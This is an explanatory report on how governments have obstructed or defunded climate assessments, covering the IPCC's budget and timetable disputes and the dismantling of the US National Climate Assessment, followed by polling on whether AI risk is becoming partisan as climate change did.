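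The rescue was affordable mainly because the IPCC costs little to run. It spent 6.8 million Swiss francs in 2018, and the largest item was travel. The panel does not pay its authors, two other UN bodies provided its two most senior staff, and seven governments supported the technical units that help authors. A few environment ministries could cover a $2 million gap. If the authors had been paid, a hostile government could have stopped their salaries, and replacing them would have cost far more.

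### What line-by-line approval does

The next dispute was over how UN climate talks should acknowledge an IPCC report. The 2015 Paris climate conference had asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and governments, including the United States, approved the summary in October 2018. At UN talks in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait were willing only to "note" it. The State Department said that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. Because the talks required consensus, the disputed paragraph was dropped, and the conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

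Policymakers continued to use the IPCC's work after it lost a formal endorsement. In June 2019 Britain made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target, on advice from its Climate Change Committee that drew on the IPCC's report.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the panel's best-known protection, line-by-line approval of each summary. Authors draft the summary from the underlying chapters, and governments send written comments. At the approval meeting, the chair puts each sentence on a screen, and any delegation may object or propose other wording. The authors then say whether the chapters support the change. If delegates still disagree, a smaller group drafts a compromise. The sentence passes when nobody objects, and the authors later correct any inconsistencies between the chapters and the summary.

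This lets governments remove a true sentence but not insert one that the authors consider false. Governments also find it harder to disown what they leave in. When Seitz attacked the editing of chapter 8 in 1996, governments had already agreed to the sentence about human influence.

Embarrassment does little to restrain a government that doesn't feel it. When the United States accepted the 1.5°C report, it said this did not imply endorsement of the findings, and two months later it acted on that position. Approval also binds the officials who gave it much more than it binds their successors from another party.

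Government approval weakens the summaries most where a finding bears on who should act or pay. At the 2014 approval meeting in Berlin for the volume on cutting emissions, delegates could not agree on how to present emissions by country income group, so they removed the figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject because someone was uncomfortable with each deleted passage. The full material stayed in the chapters, where specialists could find it, but ministers rarely read the chapters, so the cuts fell on the part of the assessment most useful to them.

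Approval is slow, too. The 2022 meeting on the equivalent volume lasted two weeks and still ran over through a weekend. Small delegations suffer most from overruns because they have nobody to take over when a negotiator has to sleep or catch a flight.

### The United States leaves a body with no exit

Trump's second administration went further than withholding money. In February 2025, it barred American officials from attending the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou, China. This was the first IPCC plenary the United States had missed, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal. NASA also ended the contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. The agency then abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, the working group's American co-chair.

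Of these setbacks, losing the support unit did the most practical damage, because its staff help authors organise drafts and respond to thousands of review comments. Governments still met in Hangzhou, where they agreed the outlines of all three main reports and opened the search for authors (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025).

The US government nominated nobody, but the IPCC also accepts nominations from its observer organisations, which include universities. American universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which collected nominations and submitted them through this route. In August 2025, the panel's elected scientific leaders chose 664 experts from all the nominees. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with American affiliations across the three reports, or about 8%.

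Nomination puts a scientist on the list but doesn't pay for travel to meetings. Governments normally pay for their own authors, and the IPCC pays only for those from developing countries, so the alliance and several philanthropies have been raising money for the Americans. The scientists' employers still allow them the time, which is easier for a university than for a federal laboratory under a hostile administration. The academic route therefore works better for professors than for government scientists, whose agencies hold much of the country's expertise in satellites and weather.

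On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw completely from the IPCC. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the memorandum published in the Federal Register, names 66 bodies and lists the IPCC as a non-UN organization, although two UN bodies founded it. The United States had already largely stopped participating. It had missed a second meeting, in Lima in October 2025, and had paid nothing that year.

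The legal meaning of withdrawal from the IPCC is also unclear. The UN climate convention is a treaty, so leaving it takes written notice and a year's wait, and experts disagree about whether a later president would need the Senate's consent to rejoin. The IPCC has no comparable procedure. Every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by staying away and can return by sending a delegation.

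The loss of American money is harder to dismiss. Carbon Brief calculated that the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. That came to about $67 million, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor gave. If American officials stay away, they will also have no say over the wording of the seventh assessment. Their absence would remove one source of deletions, but a future administration could truthfully say that the United States never agreed to the text.

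### Obstruction from inside

The seventh assessment's worst problem started before Trump returned to office. Since January 2024, governments have failed to agree on when to publish its three main reports, which cover climate science, the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and ways to cut emissions. Many governments want all three in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for some reports to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

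Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that delegates there reduced seven possible schedules to four. Two would finish all the reports by September or October 2028. A compromise would delay only the report on cutting emissions, to February 2029. The slowest, based on Saudi and Indian submissions, would publish the climate science report in May 2028 and the other two in April and July 2029.

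There are respectable arguments for more time. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedules give them about three years. India says rushing would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part, and Saudi Arabia points to overlapping reviews and the limited capacity of small governments. India also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, before most of the reports could appear even on a fast schedule.

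But the countries with the least capacity mostly disagree with those speaking on their behalf. Jayanta Basu (2026) reported in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that small island states and the least developed countries have pushed for completion by 2028. An observer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accepted in *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* that some governments had raised genuine concerns about inclusion and capacity. Sincere objections are therefore hard to separate from tactical ones, which makes delay convenient for a government that would prefer the reports to miss the stocktake.

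The quarrel then spread to the budget, because some countries thought the spending plans assumed a particular timetable. The Addis Ababa meeting ended without an agreed budget for 2027. Money was already short. Earlier in the year, an IPCC official told delegates in Bonn that the panel had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget, the news agency PINA (2026) reported. But the lack of an agreed budget was the more immediate danger. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without one the secretariat may not spend even the money it has, on author meetings or anything else.

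Governments met online in the first days of December and agreed a partial budget, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make an online meeting difficult. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than 10 African countries had managed to take part.

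The official announcement said that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He agreed that the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

Governments again put off deciding the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned in April 2026 that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later reports have got their way without having to win a vote or persuade anyone.

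Meanwhile, the IPCC's authors and reviewers, including about 50 from the United States, have kept to their schedule of meetings. According to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, Skea considers the past couple of years the most challenging of the last 15 and says that not knowing the deadlines makes life harder for people who volunteer hundreds of hours. In November, scientists working on the reports issued an open letter about the funding and the timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

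### Design or demand?

The panel's rules on authors, pay and nominations explain a good deal of its survival, but timing also helped. The IPCC's assessment cycles don't line up with US presidential terms, so a hostile administration is rarely in office for a whole cycle. Trump's first term fell within the sixth cycle, which ran from 2015 to 2023, and that cycle's three main reports all appeared after he left office. The seventh cycle formally began in July 2023, according to the IPCC (2026), and Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Under the Saudi and Indian plan, the slowest of the proposed schedules, two of the three reports would reach governments for approval after that, when a new administration could take up the US seat again. Nobody seems to have argued for delay on those grounds.

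These rules do not explain why France multiplied its payment by ten in 2018, however. The IPCC has always depended on voluntary contributions. It had a surplus in 2018, but by October 2025 it was reporting an "accelerating decline" in contributions. The rules had not changed in between, so the contributors must account for most of the difference. In 2017, European governments wanted to defend the newly signed Paris Agreement and defy the American president. Eight years later, they were spending much more on defence and less on foreign aid, and rescuing the IPCC was no longer new to them.

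The founders expected governments to be this important. Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins showed that the Reagan administration favoured an intergovernmental panel in the 1980s partly because it did not want independent scientists setting the agenda. Including governments made the panel harder to ignore, and it gave enough of them a reason to keep the panel going when one of the most powerful turned against it.

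The events of 2026 complicate the argument that the IPCC survived because governments wanted its reports. Most governments still want them. Simon Stiell, head of the UN climate convention, told the panel's March meeting that 194 nations had stressed the importance of its work for the global stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. But the panel decides by consensus, so a few members have been able to hold up the timetable for nearly three years.

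Consensus protects the IPCC well when a government walks out, because the remaining members can carry on without it, but much less when a government stays and objects. The United States could have done more damage in Addis Ababa by sending a delegation to block the budget than it did by staying away.

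## How can a government disable a climate assessment that the law requires?

The US government alone produces the National Climate Assessment, so there is no other country, such as France or Norway, to rescue it. Its main protection is the Global Change Research Act of 1990. Congress has never repealed the Act, but in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone writing the sixth edition and took down the website that held the first five.

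### One sentence in the U.S. Code

A single sentence of the U.S. Code requires an assessment every four years. It doesn't specify who should write or review the assessment, how much it should cost or whether the public should be able to read it. The Act also defines the subject loosely. The text reprinted in the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017) treats climate as one example of "global change", alongside land productivity, the oceans and ecosystems. Another clause requires the president to identify this research in each annual budget, which lets Congress see the planned spending but doesn't oblige the government to spend anything.

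The executive branch makes these choices. For the fifth edition, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set the procedures, and the US Global Change Research Program produced the report under a committee of federal officials. The White House science office oversees that committee, according to NCICS's *NCA5 HISA Implementation*.

Much of what made the assessment credible was therefore custom. In Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), five former senior officials of the programme recall that large teams from government, universities and business wrote all five editions, with several rounds of public review. Nobody told the fifth edition's authors which science to consider. NOAA released a full draft to the public in November 2022, a year before publication, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed it. The Information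 Quality Act, a general law on government data, supports some of these steps, but the detailed rules on peer review come from the White House budget office, which can rewrite them.

Even the law's deadline has been weak under presidents of both parties. According to Mother Jones, the Clinton administration, which wanted action on climate change, did not produce a comprehensive report until 2000, though it was due in 1994.

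### Disowning, editing and delay

Opponents went to court before the first assessment was finished. In October 2000 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposes climate regulation, sued with several Republican members of Congress, alleging that the government had broken the rules for preparing the assessment. They dropped the case in September 2001, after George W. Bush's White House wrote that the assessment's documents were not "policy positions or official statements of the U.S. government". The institute sued again in 2003, under the Information Quality Act, and ended that case when officials agreed to post a notice that the assessment had not been subjected to the White House's guidelines under that law.

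The suits worked because the new administration, which had inherited a report it disliked, had little wish to win. Settling let it disown the findings without disputing them, and no court found anything wrong with the science. Rick Piltz, who worked in the programme's coordinating office, later said that officials had also removed nearly all mention of the assessment from the programme's own plans and reports. The text was still available, but the agencies that were supposed to build on it had stopped referring to it.

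In 2002 and 2003 Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, edited the climate programme's strategic plan and its annual report to Congress. Cooney was a lawyer who had previously lobbied for the American Petroleum Institute. In a sentence about the difficulty of attributing ecological changes to climate, he inserted "extremely" before "difficult". A House committee later found that he and his colleagues had made at least 294 edits to the strategic plan that exaggerated uncertainty or played down the human role in warming.

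Readers could not tell which doubts came from scientists and which from a former oil lobbyist. They found out only because Piltz resigned in March 2005 and documents from the programme reached the New York Times, which published the story that June. The White House defended the edits as ordinary review, and officials in any government do comment on drafts. Cooney left the White House within days of the story and took a job at ExxonMobil.

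Meanwhile the administration had missed the November 2004 deadline for a second assessment. It planned 21 separate reports on narrower topics instead. The Center for Biological Diversity and two other environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California, Saundra Brown Armstrong, ruled that the government had unlawfully withheld the assessment. Armstrong ordered the government to deliver one by 31 May 2008, and it did so two days early.

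This is the best evidence that the Act can protect the assessment, because the deadline gave outsiders a specific requirement to enforce. But the ruling came nearly three years after the missed deadline, and a judge can more easily order a report than ensure its quality. The programme doesn't count the 2008 document among its five national assessments. The second of those five came out in June 2009, after Barack Obama became president.

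### Publishing on a day when few people read the news

The first Trump administration let the fourth assessment go ahead. It published the volume on climate science in November 2017 and the volume on effects in the United States on 23 November 2018, the day after Thanksgiving. The authors had expected the second volume to come out in December.

If officials timed the release to limit coverage, they failed. Journalists covered both the findings and the odd timing, and many led with an estimate that severe warming could cost the country about a tenth of its economic output by 2100. Trump said of the economic findings, "I don't believe it." A White House spokeswoman complained that the report had relied largely on the most extreme scenario, an objection officials raised again eight years later. Nobody has shown that officials altered the text.

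In November 2020, after Trump lost the election, the administration replaced the programme's executive director, Michael Kuperberg, with David Legates, a climatologist who doubted that warming was dangerous. Legates led the programme for about two months. The Biden administration later reinstated Kuperberg, and the fifth assessment came out in November 2023.

### Dismissing the authors and closing the website

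Trump's second administration acted much earlier in its term. In April 2025 NASA ended the contract that supplied most of the staff of the small office that coordinates the assessment. Later that month the government emailed the scientists writing the sixth edition to dismiss them and to say that it was reconsidering the report's scope. The Los Angeles Times (2026) counted more than 400 of them. Most were unpaid, so dismissing them saved very little money.

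The programme's website disappeared at the end of June. NASA at first said it would host the assessments, then decided not to. Its spokeswoman said that the programme had met its legal duty by presenting the reports to Congress, and that NASA had "no legal obligations" to host the data. That is probably right on the wording of the assessment clause alone. Congress wrote the clause in 1990, before the web was open to the public, and required only that officials submit the assessment.

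The government has not yet missed the four-year deadline. The fifth edition appeared on 14 November 2023, so the sixth is not due until November 2027. Before the dismissals, a Federal Register notice had projected a release between late 2027 and early 2028. Anyone who wanted to repeat the 2007 lawsuit would probably have to wait until the deadline passes, and by then the original authors would have been gone for two and a half years.

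### A rival report by five authors

In early 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five outside scientists, all known for disputing mainstream conclusions about climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. His department called them the Climate Working Group and asked for "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change", according to a timeline kept by Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. Emails released in court show that the group's members were already receiving instructions on 14 April, two weeks before the sixth assessment's authors were dismissed, although the Los Angeles Times puts the group's formation shortly after the dismissals.

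A minority report can be worthwhile, because large assessments can play down disagreement and a dissent may expose assumptions that most experts have stopped questioning. Wright said that he wanted to encourage debate, but the emails quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) describe a narrower purpose. An Energy Department appointee told members that their exact charge was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles, and the EPA wanted to repeal it. Another email passed on the EPA team's request "that the document be DOE-branded", meaning that it should carry the Energy Department's name.

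The group had a draft by 27 May. The department published the final report in July as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The report argued that the dangers of warming had been overstated, and EPA cited it 22 times in the proposal to repeal the finding.

More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, quickly published a rebuttal accusing the five of misrepresenting research and citing it selectively. The National Academies paid for their own review of the evidence, so the government could not stop it by withholding a contract. They concluded in a 135-page report that the science linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009. They wrote that the country "faces a future in which climate-induced harm continues to worsen" (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's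 big climate rollback*).

Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued on procedural grounds under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside groups advising the government to meet in public, keep open records and have a fair balance of members. The working group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. In September 2025 Judge William Young held that the law applied to the group, but he refused an immediate injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported that by December the Justice Department had stopped contesting the claim, and that Young ordered the group's records released within two weeks. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the Energy Department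 had violated the law's requirements for openness and balance.

By then Wright had disbanded the group. The ruling established how the report had come about but did not require the government to take it down, and the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the report was still on federal websites.

EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, on 12 February 2026, but said in a footnote that it would not rely on the group's work "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". It now argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate emissions to protect the global climate. Harvard EELP's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that EPA probably saw the scientific claims as a legal risk after the experts' criticism and the court's findings.

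That is likely, but the emails show that the legal route was under discussion before the report existed. On 21 April 2025 a member of the group circulated an essay, calling it a good explanation of why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper". The member wrote that it would be more complex to argue that research since 2010 had overturned the original finding. The critics can claim to have kept a poor assessment out of a federal rule, but there is less reason to think they came close to saving the finding.

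The repeal also shows how a government can make sound science irrelevant to a decision. If judges accept EPA's main reading of the Clean Air Act, a future administration could not use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases, however strong the evidence became. The case is moving slowly. In April 2026 some challengers asked the court to wait to call for briefing proposals until EPA had dealt with petitions to reconsider the rule, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, complained in August that there was still no schedule for arguing the merits (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026).

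### The sixth assessment in late 2026

The administration revived the Global Change Research Program in the summer of 2026 and put Matthew Wielicki, a critic of climate science, in charge. Wielicki is a former University of Alabama geochemist who calls himself a "professor in exile". Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that Wielicki had been asking people on X what to include in the next assessment. Supporters welcomed the appointment. Watts Up With That?'s *Science Over Climate Narrative* (2026) argued that returning to the programme's statutory mission, with transparent data and reproducible analysis, could help restore public trust in scientists.

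The revived programme's most prominent step so far came on 25 August, when it and the White House science office proposed adding caveats to the fifth assessment, published in 2023, that its highest-emission projections are "implausible". They gave the public 15 days to comment.

Kopp, who had helped lead the rebuttal of the working group, accepted part of the criticism. Climate scientists label many scenarios by the extra heat that human influence would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre, and the highest reaches 8.5. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp cited projections with a median of 5.1 and only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. The proposal was therefore right that nobody should treat 8.5 as the expected future. But the fifth assessment had already labelled that scenario "Very High", and under the same projections the assessment's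 lowest scenario is even less likely. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) points out that the proposal adds no caveat to the low end.

Kopp objected more strongly to the claim that an unlikely scenario has no relevance to policy. Engineers design flood defences for events they don't expect in a typical year. Researchers also use the highest scenario to study the effects of a given level of warming, such as 4°C, which more moderate emissions could still cause if the climate is more sensitive than expected. One forecast based on current policies and technology puts warming in 2100 at 2.8°C, with a range that extends to 3.9°C. Kopp wanted the government to withdraw the amendment and use the sixth assessment, with a full team of authors and peer review, to examine the newer research on scenarios.

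If the administration wants to correct how assessments use extreme scenarios, it can do so in the assessment that the law already requires it to produce. Whether it produces that assessment is a reasonable test of its motives. Officials could change the fifth edition's message by amending it, without persuading the scientists who wrote it.

In September Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, released a letter asking Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to dismiss Wielicki (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had done so or that the government had adopted the amendment.

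There had also been no prominent announcement of new authors or a draft for the sixth assessment. NOAA had called for the original authors in May 2024, three and a half years before the deadline. If the sixth edition had followed the fifth's timetable, a full draft would have been open for public comment by now. A report could still appear on time, since the five members of the Climate Working Group wrote theirs in only a few months, but it could hardly be as broad or as thoroughly reviewed as earlier editions.

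### What volunteers could save

Climate.us, a site run by former staff of the government's climate website, posted a copy of the fifth assessment after the original went offline. Officials now want to amend the text. If they do, readers will be able to compare the new version with the copy.

Replacing the next report is much harder. Days after the dismissals, two scientific societies, the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS), invited researchers to submit papers on climate change in the United States to a joint collection in more than two dozen of their journals. The collection gave the dismissed authors somewhere to publish, but the societies said it was not a replacement for the report.

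The societies can publish good studies of farming in Iowa and flooding in Louisiana without anyone judging how they fit together, so a collection of papers is not an assessment. A collection also covers only what researchers choose to submit, whereas the *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023), edited by Crimmins, had someone responsible for each of its chapters on ten American regions. Outside experts have since proposed research priorities for future assessments, which might help a later team start faster.

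Volunteers also can't give their work the official standing of a government assessment. A town engineer requesting money to enlarge a storm drain can cite a federal assessment as the government's official view of the risk, but an engineer who relies on a journal article has to defend choosing that article.

### Methods that need no new law

Officials have not had to ask Congress to change the 1990 Act for any of these methods.

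| Method | When | Did it break existing law? | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disown the report while settling a lawsuit | 2001, 2003 | No ruling that it did | The text stayed available |
| Edit the programme's documents | 2002–03 | No ruling that it did | Documents reached the press in 2005 |
| Miss the deadline | 2004–08 | Yes, a court ruled in 2007 | A court-ordered report |
| Publish on a holiday weekend | 2018 | No | Heavy press coverage |
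| Appoint a critic to run the programme | 2020, 2026 | No ruling that it did | In 2021, a new president |
| End the staff contract and dismiss the authors | 2025 | No ruling that it did | Little so far |
| Take down the website | 2025 | Probably not | Outside copies |
| Commission a rival report in secret | 2025 | Yes, a court ruled in 2026 | Rebuttals and released records |
| Amend a finished edition | Proposed in 2026 | Disputed | Public objections and the archived original |

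Some of the methods that took the least effort did the worst damage. Cooney's edits took months and came to light, while a single email broke up a team of more than 400. Courts helped only where a law set a specific requirement they could enforce, such as a date or open meetings.

A national assessment of AI risk in the United States would have less legal protection than the climate assessment, because no law like the 1990 Act requires one. Nobody could sue over a missed deadline, and an administration could order the work to stop, much as officials halted most of the American testing centre's publications in June 2026. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would still apply if an agency privately recruited outsiders to write a reassuring report about AI. But that law does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, so a department could have its own staff write the same report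 in private.

Requiring an AI assessment by law would have drawbacks as well as benefits. The 1990 Act may be one reason the administration revived the climate programme instead of leaving it closed, but the revival put Wielicki in charge of an assessment that the government must produce. An AI assessment with no statute behind it would be easier to stop, but if a hostile government stopped it, readers would at least know it was gone. A legal duty to publish could leave them with a distorted report under a name they had learned to trust.

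## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue as climate change did?

The Trump administration risked little support among its own voters when it dismissed the people writing the National Climate Assessment. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, UPI (2026) reported. AI is different so far, because most Republicans want stricter regulation of it. But Republicans and Democrats also held similar views on climate change for years after scientists first warned about it, so the present agreement on AI may not last.

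### How opinion on climate split

In 1997, about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The IPCC was nine years old by then, and Frederick Seitz had already accused it of corrupting peer review. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said the effects had begun, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The sociologist Riley Dunlap analysed these surveys for Gallup and concluded that voters were following their own party's politicians, according to a summary in Big Think's blog post *Gallup Analysis*. Big Think also reports that after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, worry about global warming rose to a record 85% among Democrats but stayed at 46% among Republicans.

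The gap has since hardened. Pew has asked for a decade how much the federal government should do about climate change, and the parties have never been less than 51 points apart, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). They are somewhat closer on whether warming is happening. In Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of it. Yet 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats told Gallup (2026) that the news exaggerates how serious warming is. Some Republicans must therefore believe that warming is happening but that its seriousness is exaggerated, which is roughly the view critics of "doomers" want people to take of AI risk.

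Aaron McCright and Dunlap traced part of the split to conservative think tanks, which in the 1990s published many documents disputing the evidence. They also pointed to the Republican victory in the 1994 congressional elections, after which committees heard much more often from scientists who doubted the danger. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a few of the same physicists had earlier disputed the evidence on other hazards, including tobacco smoke. Seitz had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

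This is good evidence of what the campaigners did, but weaker evidence that they changed voters' minds. Robert Brulle and two colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 with possible influences on public concern about climate change. Signals from party leaders and the state of the economy had large effects, while the spread of scientific information had very little. These results give little reason to expect a good assessment to prevent a partisan split.

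Democrats also contributed to the partisan divide over climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news stories carried Democratic politicians' warnings more often than Republican politicians' doubts. They also found that Republican voters became more sceptical in response, which means people can reject a correct warning because of who gives it.

A scandal did some further damage. In November 2009, hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. Inquiries later cleared them of fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source on global warming fell from 83% in 2008 to 74% in early 2010, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Other researchers blamed the recession for much of the decline in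 concern about climate in those years, so the emails probably explain only part of the decline.

### Where the parties stand on AI

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to feel more concerned than excited about it, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, the gap had closed, as Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows. In polls since then, Democrats have usually been more worried.

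Pollsters with different political sympathies have found that majorities in both parties support regulating AI. They include Fox News (2026); Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned group, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group whose results appear in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules, quotes a similar Gallup result in its *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos found the same in early October, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

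The parties are further apart on how serious the risks are (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and on whether AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the AP-NORC polling centre, 2026).

| Respondents who say | Poll | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% |
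| Government should keep AI safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, in Public Citizen | September 2025, adults | 88% | 79% |
| Protecting the public interest should be the priority | Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 83% | 77% |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, in Miami Herald | June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
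| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | Early October 2026, registered voters | 80% | 61% |
| They want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| *For comparison:* they support more federal action on climate | Pew, in Insurance Journal | March 2026, 3,524 adults | 87% | 31% |

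The widest partisan gap on AI is 24 points, less than half the gap on climate. In Navigator's poll, Republicans were slightly more supportive of regulation than independents (56%). The parties barely differ on some questions. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. In a survey by the University of Maryland's CISSM, 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats wanted a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements.

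The larger disagreements tend to follow older party arguments. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans wanted to limit the construction of data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Labow reported that the parties also differed on how much the government should prioritise minimising environmental harm from AI and competing with other countries. This could become a problem for the UN panel, which covers AI's environmental effects, whereas the International AI Safety Report has dropped them.

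Both assessments face a more direct difficulty with Republican voters. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, but only 21% picked an international organisation such as one run by the UN. The assessments don't regulate anything, but these answers suggest that many Americans would trust the scientists more than the international bodies that appoint them.

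### The 71% figure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a national survey of registered voters published on 29 September, found that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026) also reports support from more than 70% of voters for AI safety measures in those two states, which Trump carried in all three of his presidential campaigns.

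But voters who prefer guardrails can still choose a candidate for other reasons. Navigator found that only 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, although the figure for AI had tripled since December 2025. For now, the 71% is better evidence that candidates can safely support guardrails than that they would lose many votes by opposing them.

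### Do Republicans follow Trump on AI?

*Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page summary of a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In the poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said they put safety ahead of innovation. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy.

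His voters had therefore not rushed to agree with him. But another 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, and people without a settled opinion are the easiest to persuade. Some Republicans may also have been unaware of the disagreement, since 28% believed that Trump put safety first. The survey took place too soon after the posts to show a slow change in opinion, and it can't show a quick change because there was no earlier round to compare it with.

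Experiments on other subjects suggest that Trump could change Republicans' views on AI risk. In 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people in a survey that Trump supported a particular policy, such as a higher minimum wage. Republicans became more likely to back the policy, whether it was liberal or conservative. A similar test for AI would show one randomly chosen group Trump's "hoax" remark, show another group nothing, and then ask both about the risks. A third group could read a Democrat's warning, since Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that this might also make Republicans less worried.

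Opinion on one AI question has already shifted with the presidency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The shift need not reflect any change in people's views of the technology, since those asked about "the government" are probably thinking partly of whoever runs it.

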